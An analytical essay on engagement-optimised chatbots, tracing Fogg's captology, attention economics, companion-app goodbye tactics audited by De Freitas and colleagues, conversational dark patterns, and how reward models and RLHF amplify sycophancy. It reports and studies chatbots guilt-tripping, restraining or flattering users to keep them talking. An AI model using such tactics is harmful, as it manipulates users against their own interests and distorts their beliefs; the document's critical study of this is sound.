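# Engagement-optimised chatbots as a foreseeable source of harm: captology and the responsibility of AI developers

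## What are captology and engagement optimisation?

Captology is the study of computers as persuasive technologies. B. J. Fogg, a social scientist at Stanford, coined the word in the 1990s from the initials of that phrase. A persuasive technology is an interactive system whose makers intend it to change what people think, feel or do, without coercion. Fogg had health games and money-management software in mind, but the description also fits much of what came later, including social media feeds and chatbots that hold long conversations with people about their lives.

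Engagement optimisation is a narrower and more commercial idea than captology. Engagement means measured use of a product, such as messages per session, session length, days active and the share of users who return. A company optimises for engagement when it chooses designs or trains models to raise these numbers or a close proxy for them. Both ideas apply to a chatbot whose maker wants users to come back the next day, because the maker is trying to change their behaviour.

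The word "captology" is rare in the current debate about chatbots, where most people say "persuasive technology" or "persuasive design", but it survives in research. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a paper on persuasive dialogue, has a section under that heading, and *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) cites Fogg's chapter on computers as persuasive social actors. A developer can build a very persuasive chatbot without having heard of Fogg, so we shouldn't assume the industry works from his textbook. Captology offers an early and fairly careful vocabulary for asking who is trying to change whom.

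### Persuasion and intent

Fogg introduced the field at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. *Captology* (Fogg, 1997), his notice for a discussion group there, presented the word as new and described the subject as the area where computing and persuasion overlap. He wrote that education, advertising and health promotion had touched on this area, but that no discipline had made it a main concern. His examples were mild: a CD-ROM that gets children to eat more vegetables, a pocket organiser that teaches students to handle money, and a web agent that coaxes a retired couple into finishing their home page. The group's agenda already included the ethics of the subject.

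The discussion lacked definitions until a year later, when Fogg (1998) supplied some in *Persuasive Computers*. He proposed that persuasion is "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts", whatever those concern. Because the definition includes "reinforce", a product can persuade people without changing what they do, for example by keeping daily users coming back every day.

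The word "attempt" matters more because it requires intent. A rainstorm may cause people to buy umbrellas, but on Fogg's account it does not persuade them, since it has no intent. If an umbrella manufacturer could make it rain, the rain might count as a persuasive tactic. Fogg held that computers, like rain, have no intentions of their own, so a computer counts as persuasive only when it inherits an intent from people. He named three groups who can supply that intent.

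- The maker. A company designs a video game to teach children good health habits. Fogg called this endogenous intent, because the strategy sits inside the product.
- The person who passes the technology on. A mother gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become more organised. This is exogenous intent.
- The user. Someone buys a calorie counter to change their own eating. This is autogenous intent.

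As Fogg allowed, one product can involve all three kinds of intent. With chatbots, they can also conflict. Suppose a man installs a companion app because he wants to feel less lonely and, eventually, to see more people (autogenous intent). The company that built the app may want him to open it every evening (endogenous intent). These aims are compatible only until he would be better off going out. Fogg did not discuss such conflicts under the heading of intent, but his categories make them easy to describe.

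They are less useful for proving intent. Fogg conceded that inferring intent is "tricky business", and it is harder with chatbots because no employee writes the individual replies. His definition requires only that the people who created, distributed or adopted the technology meant to affect attitudes or behaviour, so there need not be intent behind each sentence. A team that writes "make the user want to return" into a chatbot's instructions plainly meets that requirement. The definition alone doesn't settle the harder case of a team that tries two models and keeps the one with better return rates without ever asking why they are better.

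Fogg also advised the young field to concentrate on endogenous persuasion and to judge success by changes in behaviour rather than attitudes. He argued that behaviour is harder to change, matters more to people who care about outcomes in the world, and can be measured without self-reports. Not needing self-reports also makes engagement numbers attractive to companies, whose servers record them for every user.

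### Tool, medium, social actor

Fogg's second framework sorts computers by the part they play for the person using them. He called it the functional triad.

As a tool, a computer lets people do something they could not do before, or do it more easily. It persuades by reducing the effort a behaviour takes or by making the behaviour seem achievable, as when a heart-rate monitor sounds an alarm if an exerciser leaves the chosen zone. As a medium, a computer provides an experience. Fogg's example was a San Francisco museum exhibit that let visitors make hypothetical sexual choices and see how those choices would affect their chances of contracting HIV. As a social actor, a computer creates a relationship and persuades as people do, through norms, approval, support and disapproval. Fogg's example was a CD-ROM for children in which a character named HB urged them to eat fruit and vegetables and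 praised them when they did.

Fogg suggested that people respond to a computer as a social actor when it shows animate characteristics such as emotion or a voice, plays an animate role such as coach, pet or assistant, or follows social rules such as greeting, apologising and taking turns. A chatbot does all three. It works by taking turns with the user, and "assistant", the word most companies use for their chatbots, was on Fogg's list of roles in 1998. A chatbot therefore sits near the social-actor corner of the triad even when its maker sells it as a tool. It also acts as a tool when it drafts a letter and as a medium when it runs an interactive story. Fogg expected these functions to overlap in most real products.

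A chatbot is very different from HB, though, because it can praise the particular thing a user has just confided, while HB had a fixed script and gave every child the same praise. Fogg and his colleague Clifford Nass published "Silicon Sycophants", a study of computers that flatter, in 1997, but the computers of that decade had very little information about users on which to base their praise.

### How attention turns into a number

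The commercial half of this history starts with a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. In the essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, Simon argued that information consumes attention as rabbits consume lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He added that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it, and suggested that his friends count the hours they spent reading their newspaper when working out what it cost them.

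Simon concluded that because attention is scarce, a well-designed information system should save it. The attention economy starts from the same scarcity, but it is a market in which firms compete for users' time and earn money from it. *The Attention Economy and the Net* (Goldhaber, 1997) gave an early account of it, in the same year as Fogg's first notice. Michael Goldhaber argued that whenever information flows to a person, attention flows back, and that attention would be the scarce good of the internet because each of us can fully attend to only about one other person at a time. He thought that even a conversation is mainly an exchange of attention, and that one side loses interest unless the exchange stays roughly equal. Mass media get round this with what he called illusory attention, as when a television presenter seems to look straight at the viewer.

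Goldhaber assumed that few people would ever say a computer understood them. Chatbots undermine that assumption because they give any number of people at once something that feels like individual attention, without requiring equal attention in return.

Firms earn money from attention in two main ways, and the two reward slightly different things. With advertising, the arithmetic is roughly

revenue = users × time per user × ads shown per hour × price per ad.

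More time means more places to put an ad. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lists among the things that could change its results both its reliance on advertising and "our ability to retain or increase users and engagement levels". With a flat monthly subscription, extra hours bring in nothing and cost the company computing power. What counts is how long the customer keeps paying:

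revenue per customer = monthly price ÷ share of customers who cancel each month.

A subscription business has a reason to care about habit and attachment, even if it would be happy for people to send fewer messages, because it earns more from customers who stay longer. A $20-a-month product that loses 10% of its customers every month earns an average of about $200 from each one. If it loses only 8% a month, it earns about $250.

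Chatbot companies now use both models. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that advertising in ChatGPT had reached a rate of $1 billion a year within 200 days of launch. This revenue comes alongside subscriptions and business sales, and helps pay for a free tier in a product with more than a billion weekly users. It amounts to only a little under a dollar a year per weekly user. By October, the company was describing new tools for measuring the effect of ads, and a weekly audience of 1.2 billion, in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). OpenAI, like its rivals, therefore has a financial reason to track how much people use its product, though this doesn't prove that anyone there tunes the model to hold people longer.

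Teams act on such numbers through A/B tests. Suppose a companion app wants to compare two ways of ending an evening chat. Half the users, chosen at random, get "Good night", and the other half get "Good night, and tell me tomorrow how the interview went". The team counts how many in each group open the app the next day. With 100,000 people in each half, a rise from 40% to 41% is about four and a half times the standard error, far more than chance would normally produce, so the team gives everyone the second message. The team now knows that this message brings more people back, but it can ship the change without finding out whether they came back because they felt cared for or because they felt guilty. A large company can run many such tests at once, and small gains add up.

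### How a company makes a chatbot

A chatbot can become optimised for engagement at several stages of development, and an outsider could spot this much more easily when it happens at some stages than at others.

The first stage is pretraining. Engineers use a very large body of text to adjust a neural network repeatedly until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The result is a large language model, which can continue almost any text but does not respond in a consistent way. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions. Engagement goals influence this stage least, although a team that wants a model to role-play well can add more fiction and dialogue to the training text.

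Fine-tuning shapes how the model replies. The company first trains it on sample conversations so that it replies as a helper or as a character. Then people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, or ordinary users press a thumbs-up button, and the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Further training shifts the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot should become more accurate if the scores reflect accuracy, but a team that scores replies by whether the user kept talking is training the model itself for engagement, which can produce manipulative replies that nobody wrote.

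The system prompt, which comes next, is a block of instructions in ordinary language that the company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can set the chatbot's name, tone and forbidden subjects. It can also tell the chatbot to be a girlfriend who has missed the user all day. Such an instruction takes a minute to write, needs no model training, and is a direct way to produce simulated intimacy, meaning chatbot behaviour that imitates closeness.

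A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so a chatbot's memory is separate software that saves notes or old messages and inserts the relevant ones into the new conversation. This helps someone in the middle of a long project, and it also lets the chatbot ask about a sick dog the user mentioned in an earlier conversation. The product team decides what to save and when the chatbot should bring it up.

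The interface comes last. It includes the text box, the voice, the face if there is one, the notifications, the paywall and whatever appears when someone tries to leave. Methods from social media need the least change here, and A/B tests are quick to run.

Different companies may control different parts of this. A small companion business can rent its model from a larger developer and build only the prompt, the memory and the app. Investigators can read a prompt or a notification directly, but a habit that came out of fine-tuning is spread across billions of numbers inside the model, so they have to look for evidence of it in the training records or test how the chatbot behaves.

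### Companions and assistants

General-purpose assistants should be considered alongside companion chatbots, which companies market for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), a report by the US campaign group Public Citizen, defines companion products by their primary use, human-like interaction, but with good reason deals with "companion-like" products under the same heading.

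The most direct evidence comes from Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, who released the study in 2025. They surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, a companion app that dates from 2017. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Participants ranked sixteen roles the chatbot might play for them, with 16 as the top rank. Some of the average ranks were:

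| Role | ChatGPT | Replika |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Advisor | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

Users' views of the chatbots partly match the marketing. ChatGPT's users ranked "assistant" first and Replika's ranked "friend" first, and hardly any ChatGPT user treated it as a partner. But "advisor" ranked high for both, and Replika's users ranked "assistant" level with "partner". Both groups placed about equal trust in their chatbot's competence, while emotional trust was clearly higher among Replika's users.

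Interviews with 15 Replika users and 15 ChatGPT users showed how people drift from one use of a chatbot to another. About half of the Replika users also gave it practical work, such as help with writing or a foreign language. About a third of the ChatGPT users went to it for emotional support, often after some upheaval. One man had moved to a new city and felt isolated. Another first asked about his son's chronic illness and later confided in the chatbot about how he was coping. Neither had been looking for a companion. Many other ChatGPT users resisted using it this way, some because they feared becoming dependent.

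These were heavy users, and the researchers recruited many of them from online groups for fans of the two products, so the proportions are a poor guide to the public at large. In earlier studies that Manoli and colleagues review, around a fifth of ChatGPT users used it for social and emotional purposes, and around a tenth of Replika users used it for practical ones. A Virginia legislative commission's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, and adds that many users report turning to them for emotional or mental health support. The exact share is uncertain, but if only one in a hundred of ChatGPT's weekly users relied on it for company, that would be 12 million people who had not signed up for a companion app.

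## Which techniques for holding attention carry over to chatbots, and what does simulated intimacy add?

Social media companies have spent two decades learning how to bring people back to an app and keep them there. Most of their techniques have a counterpart in chatbots. Unlike a feed, a chatbot can also behave like someone who would be sorry to see the user go.

### Two models of habit-forming design

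Fogg's 2009 behaviour model explains why a person performs a single act. His page *Fogg Behavior Model* summarises it as B = MAP, a mnemonic rather than a calculation, meaning that a behaviour happens when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide. Motivation is how much the person wants to do something, ability is how easy it is for them, and the prompt is the cue to do it now. Motivation and ability can compensate for each other to some extent, since people will do a hard thing they badly want to do and an easy thing they barely care about, but without a prompt the behaviour doesn't happen. Fogg used to call the prompt a "trigger", but he changed the term in his 2019 book because "trigger" had acquired bad associations, as The Behavioral Scientist's *The Fogg Behavior Model* explains.

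Chatbots do unusually well on ability, meaning how easy a behaviour is to do. The Behavioral Scientist compares ability to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, so something fast and free may still fail because it takes too much thought. Answering a chatbot's question about how the day went takes less nerve than posting a photo for four hundred acquaintances, because there is no audience, and the user can do it in a few words at any hour.

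Fogg holds that whenever a behaviour fails to occur, at least one of the model's three elements is missing. Unless someone measures motivation and ability beforehand, no result could contradict this claim, which is a weakness in the model as a theory. Designers use the model as a checklist, and it works well enough for that purpose.

Nir Eyal, a writer on product design, dealt with repetition in his book *Hooked* (2014). His hook cycle has four steps.

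1. Trigger. A notification, or a feeling such as boredom, sets the person off.
2. Action. The person does the simplest thing that might bring a reward, such as opening the app. Eyal used Fogg's model to explain this step.
3. Variable reward. The person gets something good, but can't predict how good.
4. Investment. The person puts something in, such as a photo or a preference, which improves the product for them and sets up the next trigger.

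A companion chatbot fits the cycle easily. Someone feels low in the evening, types a sentence, gets a reply that may be dull or touching, and mentions an interview the next day. The company now has a reason to send a message the next afternoon. After enough rounds, it hardly needs to send messages, because the low mood has become the trigger.

### From the feed to the conversation

Notifications are prompts in Fogg's sense. A social network mostly has to wait for someone to post or comment before it has news to send, but a companion app can generate its own material. Its server can have the language model write a message in the character's voice, mention the user's interview, and send it at six in the evening as if a friend had written it. Because these proactive messages don't depend on other people's activity, the company can send as many as it likes and time them for when each user is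 most likely to answer.

An endless feed removes the place where a reader would naturally stop, such as the bottom of a page. Conversations have stopping places too, usually after one side has answered the other. A chatbot that ends every reply with a question removes them, so the user has to be slightly rude to leave. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of manipulative patterns in chatbot conversation, calls this "interaction padding", a term that also covers needlessly long answers. It also cites press reports that conversational search services are trying out "sponsored follow-up questions", which turn the next question into an advertisement. Many follow-up questions are useful, such as those a good doctor asks. A rough test is whether the answer would change the help the user gets.

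Variable rewards explain part of the pull of a feed, where most items are dull and a few are not. Animal experiments showed that unpredictable rewards produce more persistent behaviour than rewards that come every time, and slot machines exploit the same tendency in people. Chatbot replies are also unpredictable, because the software usually draws each token at random from a set of probabilities produced by the model. The same message can therefore get a flat reply one evening and a strikingly apt one the next. Some companion apps let the user swipe to see another version of a reply, much like pulling a slot machine's lever again. Unpredictable replies don't prove that a developer intended to exploit this tendency, since randomness also helps to avoid the repetition that tends to occur when a model always picks the most likely token.

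A streak counts the consecutive days on which someone has used a product, and people keep returning because they fear losing it. Snapchat keeps one for each pair of friends who send each other pictures daily, which at least keeps the two in touch. The equivalent in some companion apps is an affection level, a score that rises as the user talks to a character and may unlock warmer or more sexual behaviour. Here, though, the company decides how one side of the relationship behaves, and it can lower the score when the user stays away.

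Stored investment is what people would lose by leaving a product. On a social network, this means their photos, their followers and a feed that has adapted to them. On a chatbot, it is mainly the system's memory of what they have confided, which can make later replies fit better. A rival product starts with none of it. A user could copy the facts into another app, but the new character would not be the one they had confided in. Memory also makes the other techniques more effective. A proactive message about an interview the user has mentioned is much harder to ignore than a generic one, and a follow-up question about the user's sister feels like interest.

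### Social rules and machines

Unlike a feed, a chatbot addresses the user directly, and experiments since the 1990s suggest that people respond to this much as they would to a person. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) gathers thirty-five studies in support of that idea. Reeves and Nass repeated experiments from social psychology with a computer or another medium in place of one of the people.

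Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, used this method to study flattery. Forty-one people worked with a computer on a shared task. A later Japanese paper on computer messages and mood, *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, describes the task as a guessing game in which the person thought of an animal and the computer tried to name it by asking yes-or-no questions. One group received generic feedback, a second received "sincere praise", and a third received flattery, which they knew was unrelated to how well they had done.

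The flattered group still felt better, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the interaction and the computer than the people who got generic feedback. Their responses were similar to those of the people who got sincere praise. Nass and Yen, in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, describe what seems to be the same experiment and add that people judged the flattering computer to be as smart as the accurate one, even though the experimenters had told them that it could not evaluate their work.

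The experiment split forty-one people into three groups of about fourteen, enough to reliably detect only large differences, roughly a standard deviation or more. Participants rated their own feelings after a single short session. The results are good evidence that knowing praise to be empty doesn't always cancel its effect, but they give little indication of how large or lasting the effect is.

People who rely on the praise for something important may react differently when they realise it is flattery, because they have a reason to feel let down that players of a guessing game did not. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what ChatGPT users post about its flattery, describes people who lost motivation and began to doubt their work after realising that the chatbot had been flattering them.

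Other experiments limit the claim that people treat computers as people. In *Criticism or Praise?*, Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004) had 134 students answer trivia questions on a computer that either praised or criticised them, in writing or aloud. Those who received written criticism reported more motivation and more confidence in their ability, remembered more, and thought the computer was more intelligent. This counts against the idea that flattery always works best, but Bracken and colleagues still saw it as a social response, because people often take a teacher's criticism as a sign that the teacher expects more of them.

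Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, challenged the idea more directly. They gave everyone the same scripted text conversation with a computer, but led some participants to believe they were talking to a person. Those participants put considerably more effort into the relationship. Chiasson's 2004 thesis ran similar tests on children and adults, and found little evidence of the effect in children.

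Chiasson also describes two older objections. The first was that only people who don't understand computers would respond to them socially, but the participants in the original studies had plenty of experience with computers. The second was that people were really responding to the programmer. Nass and his colleagues answered that participants said they hadn't thought about the programmer, and that they treated two computers as separate social actors even when they assumed the same person had programmed both. So people seem to apply some social rules to computers, though more weakly than to each other, and often while knowing that they are dealing with a computer. A notice saying "this is an AI" may therefore be less effective than one would hope.

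All of these experiments used computers with very few social cues. In his textbook *Persuasive Technology* (2003), Fogg argued that such cues trigger social responses automatically, though he conceded that no study had shown exactly how. Companion apps use many more of them, some more misleading than others. When a chatbot writes "I remember you hate hospitals", the claim is partly true, because the memory software has found a saved note. But retrieving a note takes almost no effort, whereas a friend who remembers has shown that they were listening. A typing pause is also partly real, since a model needs time to generate text, but an app that shows three moving dots for longer than the model needs is imitating a person choosing their words.

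"I missed you" is the claim with the least basis. Even if a language model could have feelings while it produces text, nothing in the software thinks about a particular user between visits. The phrase can still hold a user's attention because it prompts the user to give something in return. In another experiment, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer, and worked longer and better for it. A user who feels that a chatbot has been kind may think it unfair to close the app while it is still replying.

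### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user says goodbye, the moment when such feelings are most useful to a company. To check whether people say goodbye to chatbots, they first searched old conversations for sixty common expressions such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". Between 11% and 23% of conversations contained one, depending on the chatbot, as did more than half of the longest conversations. Most people, then, leave without saying goodbye, but the most engaged users often announce that they are leaving, and an app can detect this and respond.

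The researchers next audited six popular companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, 1,200 times in all. Two people read every reply and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic.

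- Premature exit: the reply makes the user feel that they are leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?").
- Fear of missing out: it hints at something worth staying for, such as a selfie the character has just taken.
- Emotional neglect: it implies that the character will suffer ("Please don't leave, I need you!").
- Pressure to respond: it puts questions to the user that seem to demand an answer.
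- Ignoring the goodbye: it carries on as if the user had not sent one.
- Restraint: it suggests that the user can't go without permission, for instance by describing the character grabbing their arm.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Across those five apps it was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced none. A companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them, but Flourish is only one app, with a different purpose and a different business, so we can't tell which of its features made the difference.

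These figures describe how the apps behave after four exchanges with someone new, because the researchers opened a new account or conversation each time. The apps could treat someone who has talked to them for a year better or worse. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers also picked popular characters at random. Users create Character.ai's characters, and one may have deliberately written a character to be jealous. That makes it harder to say who decided on the behaviour, though it doesn't excuse a company that puts the character on its front screen.

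To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion, Jessie, on GPT-4. In May 2025 they had 1,161 adults chat with it for fifteen minutes. Each person then sent a goodbye and received either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. The researchers did not test ignoring the goodbye. Participants could immediately press a button to end the conversation or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange from an imaginary app, with the same five manipulative replies and a blander neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

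| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

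Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The headline figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, refers only to messages in the fear-of-missing-out group and seems to count the increase over the neutral group. The plain ratio, 3.60 messages to 0.23, is nearly 16. Both multiples are large because the neutral group sent so few messages. The most effective tactic added between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half. That gain would be valuable to a company with millions of users, but it is far from evidence of compulsion.

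The reply that worked best was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the rise in time, messages and words. When the researchers read a sample of the conversations that had continued, everyone who had received this reply had shown curiosity, often by asking what the one more thing was. With all five tactics, anger also accounted for some of the extra messages and words, but not for extra time. People stayed just long enough to object, and one asked Jessie, "Are you threatening me?" Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. Guilt might take longer than a fifteen-minute acquaintance to develop.

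Across the same sample of 250 conversations, about 75% of people repeated that they were leaving, and about 43% replied politely. Some comforted Jessie as they left, and one person whom the chatbot had "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back after eight that evening. They were following the same social rules as people in the 1990s experiments. These replies also show why engagement is a flawed measure of success, because a company's server would count "I said I'm going" as another message even though the person was trying to leave.

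A further experiment, with 1,160 people from a nationally representative American sample, compared five minutes of chat with fifteen before the goodbye. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well after both. On a 100-point scale, people who got it were more curious than people who got a neutral farewell (about 68 against 51), but they did not enjoy continuing the conversation any more (about 57 in both groups). This tactic evidently does not require attachment to the chatbot. Chats of five or fifteen minutes are too short to test whether attachment would make the needier tactics stronger.

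The tactics differ greatly in what they might cost a company. Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond all made people readier to quit and to warn others about the app. With restraint and emotional neglect, people also thought the company more deserving of a lawsuit. Premature exit and fear of missing out didn't raise the intention to quit at all. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such mild tactics escape notice, but their own ratings point to something slightly different. People rated all five tactics, including fear of missing out, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They noticed the hook and didn't much mind it. (They were reading about an imaginary app, so what they would do with an app they had come to like is less certain.)

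A developer who ran an A/B test that counted only messages after the goodbye would keep all five tactics. One who followed customers for six months might well drop the clingy ones and keep "one more thing", which gained the most messages and put people off least. The apps don't seem to have been tuned this way. Emotional neglect was the second most common tactic in the audit, although it gained the fewest messages and put people off badly, while the most effective tactic was only the fourth most common. Many of these replies seem more likely to have come from characters written to be needy, or from patterns the models learned in training, though De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open.

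### What users notice

Shi and colleagues studied a wider range of chatbot behaviour and asked people what they thought of it. In web design, a dark pattern is layout or wording that steers users, for the provider's benefit, towards something they would not have chosen. Shi and colleagues extend the term to conversation. Unlike Fogg, who counts nothing as persuasion without human intent, they do not require that anyone intended the effect, so they can include replies that nobody planned. They drew up eleven patterns from earlier research and 482 incidents in public databases, and wrote a short scenario for each, with one manipulative and one neutral reply.

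They then interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29, without telling them that one reply in each pair was manipulative. Of the 34, 31 objected to simulated intimacy and to a chatbot that recommended particular products. Only 19 noticed interaction padding, and 17 noticed excessive flattery. People missed these patterns because they mistook them for politeness or were concentrating on the task.

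The high figure for intimacy was to be expected, because in that scenario a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexually explicit with a fourteen-year-old. It is little evidence of whether an adult would notice a companion chatbot that greets them slightly too warmly. The padding scenario also covered only half of its heading, because it used an overlong answer to a coding question but no string of follow-up questions.

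The overall rate of recognition is uncertain too. Shi and colleagues report that people recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases, or 83%, but also that the average person recognised about 7.5 of the eleven patterns, or 68%. The interviewers explained the pattern to anyone who had missed it, so the higher figure may include people who agreed only after the explanation. The comparison between patterns is more useful than either overall rate, but it also comes from a small, young group, many of them students of computing or design.

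In 57 of the 310 cases where people recognised a pattern, they still preferred the manipulative reply. For flattery, it was 8 of 25. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". This fits the 1997 experiment, in which people enjoyed praise they knew to be empty, and the farewell ratings, in which they forgave a hook they had noticed. The results also make it harder to argue that users can protect themselves by learning to spot such techniques. Some will spot the technique and still want it, and it isn't obvious that they are always wrong to. An adult who likes a flattering chatbot and knows that it flatters has a better claim to be choosing freely than someone who can't get away from a conversation.

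### Persuading people to stay and persuading them of a view

A chatbot can hold someone's attention without changing their mind about anything. Most of the people who kept writing to Jessie still meant to leave and enjoyed the chat no more than anyone else, so the reply had briefly changed what they did but little else. Conversely, a chatbot might talk a voter out of an opinion in one conversation, even if the voter never used it again. Fogg's definition of persuasion covers both cases because it includes behaviour as well as thoughts. Shi and colleagues separate them, classing padding, flattery and simulated intimacy as manipulation of engagement, and uncritical agreement and political slant as manipulation of belief.

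A researcher can test whether a chatbot holds people's attention by comparing how long they stay and how often they return, but has to ask what they believe before and after using it to test whether it changes their views. A company that records only how long users stay and how often they return could change their views without knowing it.

That could happen quite easily, because agreement can both bring users back and change what they believe. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In April 2026 the American radio station WYSU (2026) published an NPR story about research by the computer scientist Myra Cheng and her colleagues, who found that people trusted and preferred sycophantic chatbots, and that these chatbots made them less willing to apologise after a quarrel. In the same story Ishtiaque Ahmed, of the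 University of Toronto, compared such chatbots to social media, because both use "addictive, personalized feedback loops". A company that used sycophancy only to bring users back could also leave them more convinced that a quarrel was someone else's fault.

Sometimes the belief then helps to keep the user coming back. A ChatGPT user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* described people who drift away from their friends because the chatbot keeps telling them they are right and their friends are the problem. If that is accurate, their changed view of their friends leaves the chatbot with less competition for their time. But this is one person's account of other people, and it can't show how often this happens.

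*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models from several developers by rating their replies to 60 opening messages, scoring flattery and agreement separately. It found no substantial upward trend in either score over time, so we should not assume that competition for users makes chatbots more flattering with every release.

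## How can training on user approval produce manipulation that nobody wrote?

Engineers who train a chatbot on user approval pick a sign of approval, such as a thumbs up or a return visit, and the training makes the chatbot give more of the replies that get it. Some of those replies may be manipulative, and the engineers may release the chatbot without having seen any that were.

### From a thumbs up to a different reply

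The company first logs what users do after each reply, such as pressing thumbs up, sending another message within ten minutes, or opening the app again the next day. It treats these actions as good signs, and usually labels a reply 1 if the action followed and 0 if it didn't. The reward model learns to predict these labels, so it can score replies that no user has seen.

If people compare pairs of replies instead, engineers usually fit the scores so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one reply to the other. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, a 1-point gap means people choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time.

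The simplest way to use the scores is to have the chatbot draft several replies and send the one that scores highest. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. The chatbot would give a candid reply 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores flattery higher. With four drafts, the chance that at least one flatters is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so the user will probably get flattery even though the chatbot itself has not changed. With sixteen drafts, the chance rises to 97%.

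Reinforcement learning does change the chatbot, by making high-scoring replies more likely. Engineers also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, because a reward model is reliable only on replies like those it learned from. The training therefore tries to maximise

expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model.

The divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. β is the price of change, so a low β lets the training chase the reward harder. If the training could reach the exact maximum, the result would be

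new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose candour scores 0 and flattery scores 1 for the business plan, and β is 0.5. Candour's weight stays at 0.8, while flattery's becomes 0.2 × e², or about 1.48. Dividing each by their total of 2.28 gives 35% for candour and 65% for flattery. Training stops there because of the penalty. The original model scores 0.20 on the objective above, a model that always flatters scores slightly less, and the 65% mixture scores 0.41. Halving β would raise flattery to 93%.

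Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a chatbot more sycophantic. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Under light training, agreement with users' false beliefs rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavy training, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can raise it even if correcting replies score higher on average. The effect almost disappears if the starting model hardly ever agrees with falsehoods, because training can only multiply the probability of replies the model already gives.

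That protection weakens if a company trains repeatedly and measures the penalty each time from the newest model instead of the original. With the same numbers, flattery that starts in 0.1% of replies rises to only 0.7% after one round, but to about 75% after four.

### Companies that optimised for engagement

Microsoft was aiming for long conversations well before large language models made chatbots fluent. In 2014 it released XiaoIce in China, a companion with the persona of an eighteen-year-old girl. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe how they optimised it for conversation turns per session, which averaged 23. Their audience figure of more than 660 million counts everyone who had subscribed, in five countries. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), published earlier that year, gives the same average and more than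 100 million unique users. It also lists a session in China that ran for 7,151 turns and over 29 hours as a sign of the chatbot's value to people.

Zhou and colleagues knew that the measure could mislead. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, but people who get many of them don't come back. They therefore averaged the measure over one to six months, and kept features that shortened conversations by finishing a task quickly, because they believed these strengthened the bond with users. This removed the incentive to prolong conversations with such tricks. It also meant that a strong emotional bond counted as success, however much the user came to depend on it.

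XiaoIce's engineers improved it largely by trial and error. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots as friends, mentors and fictional characters, tied replies more directly to a measure of engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled a reply as engaging if the user kept writing after it, and trained a reward model on millions of these labels. The chatbot then drafted four replies each time, and the software sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

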